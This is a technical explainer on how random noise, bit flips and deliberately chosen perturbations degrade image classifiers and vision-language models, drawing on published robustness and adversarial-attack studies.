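noisy value = min(1, max(0, x + ε))

Here ε is the Gaussian noise with variance σ². Clipping almost never changes the value of a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) at σ = 0.1, but it does so in about 5% of draws at σ = 0.25, 32% at σ = 0.5 and 62% at σ = 1. The derivation below ignores clipping, so it is most accurate for weak noise.

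### A classifier with one straight boundary

In the linear classifier described earlier, the gap between the scores of classes A and B is itself a weighted sum of the inputs:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each w is now the difference between the two classes' weights for one input. The label is A if f is positive and B if it is negative. Noise adds w₁ε₁ + … + wₙεₙ to the score. Each of these terms has variance wᵢ²σ², and the variances add up because the terms are independent:

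variance of the score = σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = σ²‖w‖²

The symbol ‖w‖ stands for the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A sum of normally distributed values is also normally distributed, so the noisy score follows a bell curve centred on f with standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the correct label is A, the classifier makes a mistake when the noisy score falls below zero, which happens with probability

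P(error) = Φ(−f / (σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−m/σ), where m = f / ‖w‖

Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than t. The number m is the distance from the picture to the decision boundary, where the score is zero. Doubling all the weights and b would double both f and ‖w‖, so it would not change m or the error rate. For a picture at a distance of m = 0.5, the formula gives these error rates:

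| σ | m/σ | Probability of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.35 | 1.43 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 30.9% |

Accuracy holds at first because the error rate is so small at σ = 0.1 that a test on 10,000 pictures would show no loss. By σ = 0.25, the error rate is about 80,000 times higher, and accuracy has dropped. The error rate rises fastest at σ = m/√2, about 0.35 in this example, and then slowly approaches 50%, the rate for random guessing between two classes.

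Each picture in a test set has its own m, and the measured curve is an average over all of them. If half the pictures have m = 0.2 and half have m = 1, the overall error rate is 1.1% at σ = 0.1, 10.6% at σ = 0.25 and 18.4% at σ = 0.5, with nearly all the mistakes in the half close to the boundary. Measured curves therefore tend to fall more gradually than the curve for a single picture.

The formula does not include the number of pixels, although that number has a large effect on how different a noisy picture looks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a linear model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Its decision boundary is 0.23 from the clean picture. A typical noisy copy of a 32 × 32 colour picture is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. The model still labels 99 out of 100 copies correctly, because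 the noise is spread over 3,072 values and only the component perpendicular to the boundary, typically about σ in size, can change the label.

### How well deep networks fit the formula

The boundaries of a deep network are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works. For each test picture, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest mislabelled picture. If the boundary were flat, that picture would be 2.33σ away. For most pictures, the distance was close to this prediction in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

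Whatever the shape of a classifier's boundary, if it mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a picture that it gets wrong. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For a given μ and σ, the median distance to a mistake is largest when the boundary is flat. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of a mistake.

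The formula is less reliable when a picture has several boundaries nearby. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" picture would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found a mistake at 0.024, with the label "indri" (a kind of lemur). The distance to one wrong class can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest one.

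The formula also fails for some networks with unusual training. Ford and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained on deliberately perturbed MNIST images, which made it resistant to very small changes. At σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the classifier turning each pixel black or white at a threshold, a method that works only for such simple images. Small changes rarely move a pixel across the threshold, but strong noise often does.

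### Fine detail and texture

The kind of detail that noise destroys partly explains why ordinary networks have decision boundaries so close to clean pictures.

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Waves of low spatial frequency are gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and waves of high spatial frequency are fine stripes that can alternate from one pixel to the next. In photographs, a wave's strength is typically inversely proportional to its frequency. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in their test images in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Power is the square of strength, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same expected power at every frequency, which is why engineers call it white noise.

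Suppose a picture has 10,000 times as much power as the noise at one cycle per picture width. At 10 cycles the ratio is 100, and at 100 cycles it is 1. A picture 224 pixels wide contains frequencies up to 112 cycles, so the noise is about as strong as the finest detail but negligible for large shapes.

Networks rely heavily on this fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images with the low frequencies removed. The classifiers still reached about 50% accuracy, although what remained of the images was nearly invisible to people. Yin and colleagues connect this result to the texture hypothesis, the idea that networks recognise many objects more by local surface patterns, such as fur, than by overall shape. Noise easily disturbs such patterns.

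Noise has a visible effect in a network's first layer. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) compared the activations of the VGG-16 classifier for a clean and a noisy picture of a cat. Many early filters responded to the noise. In the last convolutional layer, the activations no longer looked noisy, but they were very different from those for the clean picture. This was a single example, but it shows that later layers can smooth out the noise and still produce the wrong features.

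If noise lowered accuracy only through fine detail, removing that detail from both training and test pictures should make the noise almost harmless. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a filter in front that keeps only the lowest frequencies, about 4% of the total, and removes about 96% of the noise power. The results below are averaged over the five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

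| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 44.9% | 31 points |
| ResNet-50 with low-frequency filter | 70.8% | 49.0% | 22 points |

The filter prevented less than a third of the loss, so noise at high frequencies explains only part of the damage. A network limited to low frequencies evidently becomes more sensitive to the small amount of noise that remains there. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies that affect a network most depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture.

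### Shifted values inside the network

Zero-mean noise in the pixels raises the average output of a first layer that uses ReLU. If a filter's weighted sum is zero over a smooth part of the clean image, noise makes the sum positive half the time and negative half the time. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average output rises from 0 to about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise in the sum. Later layers cannot remove this shift by averaging over many positions, because it has the same direction at all of them.

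Noise also makes activations vary more than they did in training. Suppose a first-layer filter has a weight vector of length 2 and its sums have a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean pictures. Input noise with σ = 0.1 becomes 0.44 after the usual division by 0.229, and the filter turns this into noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 in the sums. Because the variances add, the total standard deviation is about 1.0, twice the clean value. Batch normalisation still divides by the stored standard deviation of 0.5, so the next layer receives values with twice the usual spread, unless engineers re-estimate the stored values on noisy pictures.

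A shift that is similar for all pictures could push many different pictures towards the same label, and networks do collapse in this way. With strong noise, the 152-layer ResNet that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018 labelled almost everything "bottle". In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) saw three networks assign most very noisy pictures to one or two classes. The linear formula does not predict this collapse, because in it noise raises a score as often as it lowers it.

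### Measured accuracy in image classifiers

Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four ImageNet networks on 10,000 pictures with Gaussian noise of σ from 0.04 to 0.39 (10 to 100 brightness levels). At σ = 0.35, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. The two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, lost accuracy more slowly than the two shallower ones. Dodge and Karam thought the extra depth might give a network more capacity to learn features that noise does not affect, but their comparison cannot establish this because the four networks differ in many other ways.

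Later networks also lost much of their accuracy. In tests by Yin and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to an average of 44.9% over σ values from 0.08 to 0.38. Ford and colleagues found a similar loss for Inception v3, from 75.9% to 40.3%. Inception v3 scored only 36.6% on the published JPEG files of the same test, so how a tester stores the noisy images can change the result by several points.

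Some of this loss is unavoidable, because noise destroys information. But a copy of Inception v3 trained on noisy pictures averaged 67.5% on the same ImageNet-C noise, without JPEG compression. At least 27 of the 36 points that the ordinary network lost therefore came from its lack of training on noise, not from missing information.

Small pictures contain less redundant information than large ones. Ford and colleagues trained and tested each CIFAR-10 network on noise of the same strength and measured accuracies of 94.8% at σ = 0.025, 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.15, the network correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures, so it had memorised them without learning to classify new noisy pictures as well. These figures are not an upper limit, and more training data might raise them.

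The loss of accuracy depends on the task at least as much as on σ. The ordinary MNIST network mentioned above lost only 2.3 points at σ = 0.3, from 99.2% to 96.9%, because a white digit on a black background remains easy to recognise in noise.

### Comparison with people

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed the same pictures to networks and to five people. Each person saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a meaningless pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "chair". The pictures were grey, with contrast reduced to 30%. The noise was uniform, not Gaussian, so a noise width of 0.1 means every value between −0.1 and 0.1 was equally likely.

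| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |

VGG-16 was 9 points more accurate than people without noise and 31 points less accurate with it. Uniform noise of width 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, but because the images were also low in contrast, the noise was about as strong relative to the picture as σ = 0.19 would be at full contrast. At a higher noise level, people were still right 50 to 60% of the time while all the tested networks were at chance (6.25%), according to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

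In a 2017 study, Dodge and Karam added Gaussian noise with σ from 0.16 to 0.78 to pictures of dogs and asked 15 people to tell apart ten breeds. The participants had unlimited time and could look at example pictures. They did much better than VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, even after Dodge and Karam retrained the networks on noisy pictures.

The test procedure may have helped the people slightly. Each picture appeared first with the strongest noise, and a correct answer also counted as correct for all weaker levels. Someone who guessed at random among ten breeds would score 10% at the strongest of the five noise levels but about 41% at the weakest, after up to five guesses. A network that gives every noisy picture the same label gains nothing from extra attempts. The extra attempts could exaggerate the human advantage at weak noise, but they can't explain it at the strongest level, where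 everyone had only one attempt.

The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues reached a different conclusion about training, finding that networks trained on uniform noise beat people on it by a large margin. The two studies probably disagree because they trained the networks and tested the people differently. Dodge and Karam retrained on 250 pictures, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet and gave people only 200 milliseconds per picture. The advantage also depended on training with uniform noise, since networks trained on every other distortion were right on it only 11 to 14% of the time.

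By 2021, the gap had largely closed for the best models. Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared networks with 90 people in 85,120 trials. The best models beat people on most of the distorted data sets, again under brief viewing. But people and models made mistakes on different pictures, so similar accuracy does not mean they recognise objects in the same way.

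### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words. In LLaVA, one family of these models, a vision network divides a picture into small patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that a language model processes along with the question. In *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues tested two LLaVA models with σ from 0.1 to 3, after clipping.

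Rossigneux and colleagues used questions from MM-VET and ScienceQA-IMG. MM-VET questions have free-form answers, which another language model grades from 0 to 1, while ScienceQA-IMG questions are multiple-choice. To save computation, they kept only about a quarter of each picture's tokens, chosen with either FasterVLM or their own method, ClustRS.

| σ | LLaVA-1.5 with FasterVLM, MM-VET | LLaVA-1.5 with ClustRS, MM-VET | LLaVA-OneVision with ClustRS, MM-VET | LLaVA-1.5 with ClustRS, ScienceQA-IMG |
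|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.322 | 0.320 | 0.418 | 68.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.322 | 0.277 | 67.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.251 | 0.198 | 64.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 63.8% |
| 3.0 | 0.158 | 0.155 | 0.126 | 64.0% |

As expected, LLaVA-1.5 lost little of its MM-VET score up to σ = 0.1 or 0.5 and then fell steeply. LLaVA-OneVision scored higher on clean images, but it had lost a third of its score by σ = 0.5 and did worse than LLaVA-1.5 on noisy images.

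Scores on ScienceQA-IMG barely fell, because many of its questions can be answered from the text alone. At σ = 3, very little of the picture is left. After noise and clipping, a white pixel turns black in 37% of draws and stays white in only 50%, and a black pixel turns white or stays black at the same rates. A score of 64% at that noise level is therefore almost no evidence of how robust the model is to noise.

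Small differences in the MM-VET scores are unreliable. In a separate experiment with the same model, method and number of tokens, Rossigneux and colleagues measured 0.271 rather than 0.251 at σ = 1, and 0.177 rather than 0.155 at σ = 3. All the scores come from models with most of their tokens removed, so they do not measure how the models would perform with all their tokens.

Noise can change a lot inside such a model without changing its answers. FasterVLM ranks tokens by how much attention the vision network gives them. Noise with σ = 0.1 replaced 87% of the 15 top-ranked tokens, but the model's scores hardly changed. Rossigneux and colleagues explain that neighbouring patches carry nearly the same information, so the replacements were about as useful as the originals.

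### Concentrated noise of equal power

In a linear classifier, many independent errors do about as much harm as Gaussian noise with the same mean squared error. Errors that neighbouring pixels share can have a larger or smaller effect, depending on the filter's weights. For example, a filter that covers nine pixels with weights of 1/3 each has a weight vector of length 1, so independent noise with variance σ² gives its output a variance of σ². If all nine pixels instead have the same random error with variance σ², the output error is three times that error, and its variance is 9σ². In an edge filter, whose weights add up to zero, the shared error cancels completely.

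Ge, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *What's the relationship between CNNs and communication systems?*, compared noise types at equal signal-to-noise ratios on 3,670 photographs of five kinds of flower. They drew the noise from a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian and others with heavier tails, which concentrate most of the error in a few pixels. The classifier lost more accuracy as the tails grew heavier, especially when the noise was strong. Enlarging isolated specks into squares, triangles or diamonds at the same total power lowered accuracy further. The study used a small data set and reports its results only as curves, so it shows the direction of the effect but gives no reliable estimate of its size.

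The effect of isolated specks looks smaller in other measurements. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 averaged 44.9% accuracy with Gaussian noise and 42.1% with the impulse noise of ImageNet-C. This difference could arise because, for evenly spread pixel values, the impulse noise has a slightly larger mean squared error at all five strengths.

LLaVA-1.5 scored lower on MM-VET with black and white specks than with Gaussian noise of similar size, while LLaVA-OneVision scored higher. The specks replaced half of the pixels, which gives a typical error of about 0.41, and the Gaussian noise had σ = 1, which gives 0.46 after clipping. With a quarter of the tokens kept, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 0.221 with specks and 0.253 with Gaussian noise over four ways of choosing tokens. LLaVA-OneVision averaged 0.217 with specks and 0.170 with Gaussian noise over three ways. Flipped bits in 8-bit pixels resemble specks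 more than Gaussian noise, so an accuracy loss estimated from Gaussian noise with the same typical error could be too high or too low.

Noise concentrated in a single frequency can do far more damage than white noise. Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to ImageNet pictures, with a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel value, and some patterns reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 to below 30%. The same network averaged 44.9% on the white noise in ImageNet-C, which is stronger at all five levels. With a typical error of about 0.11, some waves reduced accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects in the pictures.

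## What deliberately chosen flips can do that random ones cannot

An attacker can calculate which small change to a particular picture does the most harm, and random damage is rarely as harmful. An adversarial example is a picture with a small deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong label.

### Length and direction

A 224 × 224 colour picture is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. The length of a change to the picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 almost always has a length close to 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97.

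Suppose the picture is at a distance of m = 0.5 from a flat decision boundary. By the formula Φ(−m/σ), noise of length 97 causes a wrong label only 2.3% of the time. A change just over 0.5 long that points straight at the boundary always causes one, though it is about 194 times shorter than the noise. If it is spread evenly, it alters each pixel value by about a third of a brightness level. The noise does less harm because very little of it points towards the boundary.

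Chosen bit flips can cause a wrong label with far fewer flips than random ones. Suppose a linear classifier's weight differences all have the same size. Flipping the most significant bit of a pixel value changes it by 0.502. An attacker who flips only bits that push the score towards the wrong class needs 387 such flips to cover the distance of 0.5 to the decision boundary. Random flips of the same bit partly cancel, so it takes about 37,000 of them to cause a wrong label even 2.3% of the time.

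An attacker who flips only least significant bits needs about 49,500 flips, about a third of the 150,528 input values. Roughly half of the lowest bits would move the score in the direction the attacker wants, so there are enough to choose from. Flipping the lowest bit of every value would typically cover less than 1% of the distance. In a real network, some pixel values affect the score much more than others, so an attacker can choose those and need fewer flips.

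The gap between chosen and random flips is much smaller for 32-bit floating-point inputs, because flipping the top exponent bit of one input value can ruin the prediction. An attacker can choose that bit every time, but a random flip also hits a top exponent bit once in 32 tries on average.

### How noise errors relate to the nearest mistake

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that linear classifiers withstand random noise much better than adversarial changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries and to attackers with limited freedom. Their attacker can change a picture only within k randomly chosen directions and their combinations. In a space of n dimensions, the shortest successful change then has a length of about

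√(n/k) × m

With k = n, the attacker can choose any direction and needs to move the input only a distance m. With k = 1, the attacker is limited to one random direction, and the distance needed is typically around √n × m, or 194 in the example above. Noise of that length has σ = 0.5 and causes errors 15.9% of the time.

An attacker with little freedom is still dangerous. If k is 1% of n, the required length is 10m, or 5 in the example. That is about a twentieth of the length of noise with σ = 0.25. In the linear classifier with equal weights, an attacker who controls 1% of the pixel values would have to change each of them by about 33 levels, which is roughly the change from flipping bit 5.

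Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 pictures for each of four networks, two trained on small pictures and two on ImageNet. For k between 1% and 100% of n, the shortest change they found averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. Separately, they restricted the change to faint copies of words such as "SPAIN" and still got a network to label the picture "pineapple".

Their proof requires boundaries that are almost flat, and this condition becomes stricter as k shrinks. They could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, later covered noise that hits only some values and noise from rounding, which are closer to bit flips. Their results still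 concern random errors rather than errors at chosen positions.

Ford and colleagues used the error rate under noise to infer the distance to the nearest misclassified input. The distances they measured are upper limits, because a better search might find a closer misclassified input. The isoperimetric inequality applies only to the noisy copies of a picture, so it does not prove that the clean picture is close to one.

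*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) criticizes both studies for not explaining why networks make mistakes under noise.

### The lowest-order bit and a deepfake detector

A deepfake detector classifies a picture as a real photograph or the output of an image generator. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector based on ResNet-50, using full access to its weights. Their first attack found pixel changes so small that rounding to 8 bits erased them.

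They then allowed each value to change by at most one brightness level and looked for the smallest number of pixels that would fool the detector. After each successful attack, they restored the least-changed pixels to their original values, fixed them there, and attacked again using only the rest. They drew their test pictures from a sample of 10,000 fakes, each 224 × 224 pixels.

| Share of pixels changed | Fake pictures that passed as real |
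|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 71.3% |
| 4% | 89.7% |
| Under 11% | Nearly all |

One per cent of the pixels is about 500. Making the detector classify half of the real photographs as fake was harder and required changing just under 7% of the pixels. A second detector caught 99% of the fakes from one generator, but none of them after Carlini and Farid flipped the lowest-order bit of half the pixels.

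Randomly changing 1% of the pixels by one level would match Gaussian noise with σ of at most 0.0004, which, by the flat-boundary formula, would fool the detector on almost no pictures. The first detector was also robust to ordinary damage. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real photograph, was 0.97 on clean pictures and stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring.

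The 1% figure should not be applied to other classifiers, because this detector was unusually easy to fool. An ImageNet classifier with the same architecture and picture size needed a change more than 16 times as long. Changing a pixel by one level can also take more than one flip. Raising it from 100 to 101 flips one bit, but going from 127 to 128 flips all eight. An attacker who could flip only the lowest bit of each value could move that value in only one direction, and would probably need to change more pixels.

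### One pixel of any colour

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel to any colour. Their search needed only the network's probability for each class, not its weights. It started with 400 random candidates, each a position and three colour values. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combined candidates into new ones and kept those that brought the network closer to a mistake.

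| Test pictures | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, original version | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% | not tested |
| ImageNet | not tested | not tested | not tested | 16.04% |

The table shows the share of pictures for which changing one pixel changed the label. The often-quoted first row exaggerates the effect, because the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 includes blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged pictures, and Su and colleagues also counted pictures that the networks already labelled wrongly. The second row uses only correctly labelled pictures from the original test set. The ImageNet figure comes from 150 pictures and from AlexNet, which was right on 57% of clean pictures. That figure may understate how often one pixel can change AlexNet's label, because the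 search had no more rounds than on CIFAR-10, although the pictures were about 50 times larger.

A random search over pixels and colours succeeded for 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the Kaggle pictures on the three networks. Su and colleagues give the number of random tries per picture as 100 in one place and 80,000 in another, so it's hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the better search.

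The experiment is a poor measure of single-bit faults because it could change three colour values at once, each by any amount. The average change was 123 to 158 levels per value, about as large as a flip of the most significant bit. A pixel has 24 bits, so it can change in about 16.8 million ways, of which only 24 are single-bit flips.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 later studies. Newer searches are faster, in one case by a factor of 57, and an attack on real traffic signs succeeded in 25% of tests at viewing angles up to 45 degrees. Most of the studies used small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only two provided their full code. Their success rates are not comparable because they used different networks, images and goals. Almost no standardised tests cover vision transformers, the architecture behind many recent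 image models, so it is unclear whether they are more or less vulnerable to such attacks than other networks.

An isolated odd pixel is fairly easy to repair. Morshed and colleagues report that cleaning selected patches of the picture stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt, 2023) compared four defences on three networks. The best choice depended on the network, but every recommended combination included smoothing each pixel with its neighbours. Adding Gaussian noise at prediction time did not work. These tests used known attacks, and Su and colleagues note that attackers have evaded many defences by slightly modifying their attacks.

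### Why random tests cannot rule out an attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, derived a limit on how often a random change of length up to L crosses a flat boundary at distance m:

probability ≤ ½ × (1 − m²/L²)^(n/2)

With n = 150,528 and random changes ten times as long as the shortest successful attack, the limit is about 10⁻³²⁹, so no feasible number of random tests would find the weakness. With changes 194 times as long, as in the example with σ = 0.25, the limit is 6.8%, consistent with the exact figure of 2.3%. Random tests therefore find a nearby boundary only when the noise is far stronger than the attack.

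Sutton and colleagues tested a simple attack on ImageNet pictures, and it succeeded on 94.2% of them for ResNet-50. On each picture where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as long as the attack's change, and found a wrong label for only 2.5% of these pictures. For VGG-19, the attack succeeded on 97.07% of pictures, and the random changes succeeded on 1.4% of those.

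Random changes fooled networks more often on smaller pictures. For networks that distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, random changes up to ten times as long as the attack's change fooled the network on about 41% of the vulnerable pictures. The formula's upper limit for 2,000 tries is 0.02%. The simple attack searched along only one direction, so it probably overestimated the distance to the nearest mistake. If so, the longest random changes were more than ten times the true distance. Curved boundaries could also contribute to the gap.

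A noise test still gives some information about attacks. If none of 10,000 noisy copies of a picture gets a wrong label, the true error rate is probably below 0.03%. For σ = 0.25, a flat boundary would then be at least 0.86 away from the picture. To show in the same way that the boundary is 5 away, a test would have to confirm an error rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, which no test can do. The estimate also fails when several classes are nearby, as in the panda example from Ford and colleagues.

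Noise tests are more reliable for exposing weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of bits per pixel, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that seems to help against attacks but not against noise is therefore suspect, although the digit classifier described earlier shows that a defence can work against attacks without helping against noise.

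Random bit-flip tests have a similar limitation, because an average error rate doesn't show how the harmful flips are distributed among pictures. In the Grenoble tests on LeNet, 0.10% of single flips in the input turned a correct label into a wrong one, or on average about five of the 5,484 flips tried on each picture. An attacker who can choose one flip would nearly always succeed if nearly every picture has a few harmful flips, but would usually fail if those flips are concentrated in a few pictures.

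A tester can find out whether any single flip causes an error by trying every bit. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 24,576 bits, so this takes about as many runs as Su and colleagues needed on average for one successful attack. But the same picture has about 302 million possible pairs of flips, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical. A mathematical guarantee, where one is available, covers all changes up to a given size without trying each one.

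### What attackers can actually change

A limit of a few flips is realistic mainly for an attacker who disturbs the memory hardware, for example by lowering the chip's voltage. Such an attacker has little reason to target the picture, because a damaged weight lasts much longer than a damaged picture. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) reports that random flips in 8-bit weights do little harm, but four chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.96% to 13.94% in *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021). Stutz and colleagues tested chosen flips only in weights, explicitly excluding inputs and activations, so there is little direct evidence on how many chosen flips in a picture a classifier can tolerate.

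An attacker who can edit the image file has far more freedom, because they can decode the picture, change every pixel by a level or two and save it again. The storage device then computes new error-correcting bits for the edited file, and the attacker can recompute a simple checksum, so protections against accidental flips don't detect the edit. A digital signature would detect it if the attacker doesn't have the signing key. The edit also has to survive later processing, but Carlini and Farid's one-level changes still worked after they saved the pictures as JPEG files.

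The change can be visible if nobody looks at the picture. Carlini and Farid designed a single noisy patch of 24 × 24 pixels, about 1% of the picture, and placed it on many fakes. It lowered the detector's AUC from 0.966 to 0.085, where random guessing gives 0.5. They also lowered the AUC to 0.22 without access to the detector's weights, using a substitute detector they had trained.

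## Which architectures tolerate noise and bit flips best

Large vision transformers keep the most accuracy under Gaussian noise, though part of their advantage comes from how they are trained. There is too little evidence to say which family of architectures best tolerates bit flips in the input, because researchers who compare architectures nearly always inject the faults somewhere else.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and its first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers. Attention layers then update each patch's numbers with a weighted average over all the patches, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the start. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 combines only neighbouring values at each step. In both designs, the layers that read the pixels are called the stem.

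### A test of 1,174 networks

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, measured the accuracy of 1,174 pretrained classifiers from timm, a public software library, on ImageNet images with and without Gaussian noise. The noise had σ between 0.2 and 0.44, roughly the upper half of the ImageNet-C range and a little beyond it.

They ranked all the networks on clean pictures, ranked them again on noisy ones, and compared the two:

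rank difference = rank with noise − rank without noise

Rank 1 is best, so a network that moves from 50th to 20th place has a rank difference of −30. The study then compared pairs of ViTs that shared a training recipe but differed in one design choice.

Larger patches and lower input resolution gave better rank differences, as did supervised training on labelled pictures compared with CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures with their captions. In separate experiments with ResNets, average pooling did better than max pooling.

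The table shows some of the supervised ViTs. Tiny, Small, Base and Large are standard sizes. "1K" means the model was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, and "21K" means it was trained first on a larger version of ImageNet and then on those images.

| Network | Training | Patch | Resolution | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Points lost | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
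| Base | 1K | 16 | 224 | 79.15% | 62.21% | 16.9 | −375 |
| Base | 1K | 32 | 224 | 74.90% | 58.44% | 16.5 | −506 |
| Base | 21K | 8 | 224 | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.3 | −27 |
| Base | 21K | 16 | 224 | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 | −65 |
| Base | 21K | 32 | 224 | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.4 | −327 |
| Base | 21K | 16 | 384 | 85.99% | 70.89% | 15.1 | +79 |
| Tiny | 21K | 16 | 224 | 75.46% | 40.34% | 35.1 | −111 |
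| Small | 21K | 16 | 224 | 81.39% | 62.43% | 19.0 | −165 |
| Large | 21K | 16 | 224 | 85.84% | 76.62% | 9.2 | −86 |

### Rank difference or accuracy

With 1K training, the ViT-B with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places and the one with 16-pixel patches rose 375. But the 16-pixel model was still more accurate on noisy images, at 62.21% versus 58.44%.

Kim and colleagues list nine pairs of supervised ViTs that differ only in patch size. In every pair, the network with the larger patch had the better rank difference but the lower accuracy under noise. In five pairs, it also lost more points of accuracy.

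Rank difference can mislead because a network that starts near the bottom has more places to climb. The ViT-B with 8-pixel patches started in 145th place, so it could climb at most 144 places. One point of accuracy also covers a different number of places in each ranking, about 110 between the clean scores of 79.15% and 85.10% and about 32 between the noisy scores of 62.21% and 74.50%.

Rank difference also hides the effect of network size. Measured in points lost, network size matters more than anything else in the table. ViT-Tiny lost 35 points and ViT-Large lost 9. Kim and colleagues conclude that patch size and resolution matter much more than network size, which is true of rank difference but not of points lost.

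Kim and colleagues defend rank difference by assuming that accuracy falls roughly linearly as noise grows. If network A has 85% clean accuracy and loses 5 points for every 0.1 of σ, while network B starts at 80% and loses 3, their accuracies are equal at σ = 0.25, and B outranks A beyond that. Under this assumption, a network's rank difference is the net number of such overtakings, so it reflects how steeply accuracy falls. It doesn't measure the size of the lead, which in this example is only 1.4 points at σ = 0.32. Measured curves are often flat at first and then steep, so the straight line is at best an approximation over a limited range. Kim and colleagues advise against reading much into a single rank difference and use it only to compare pairs.

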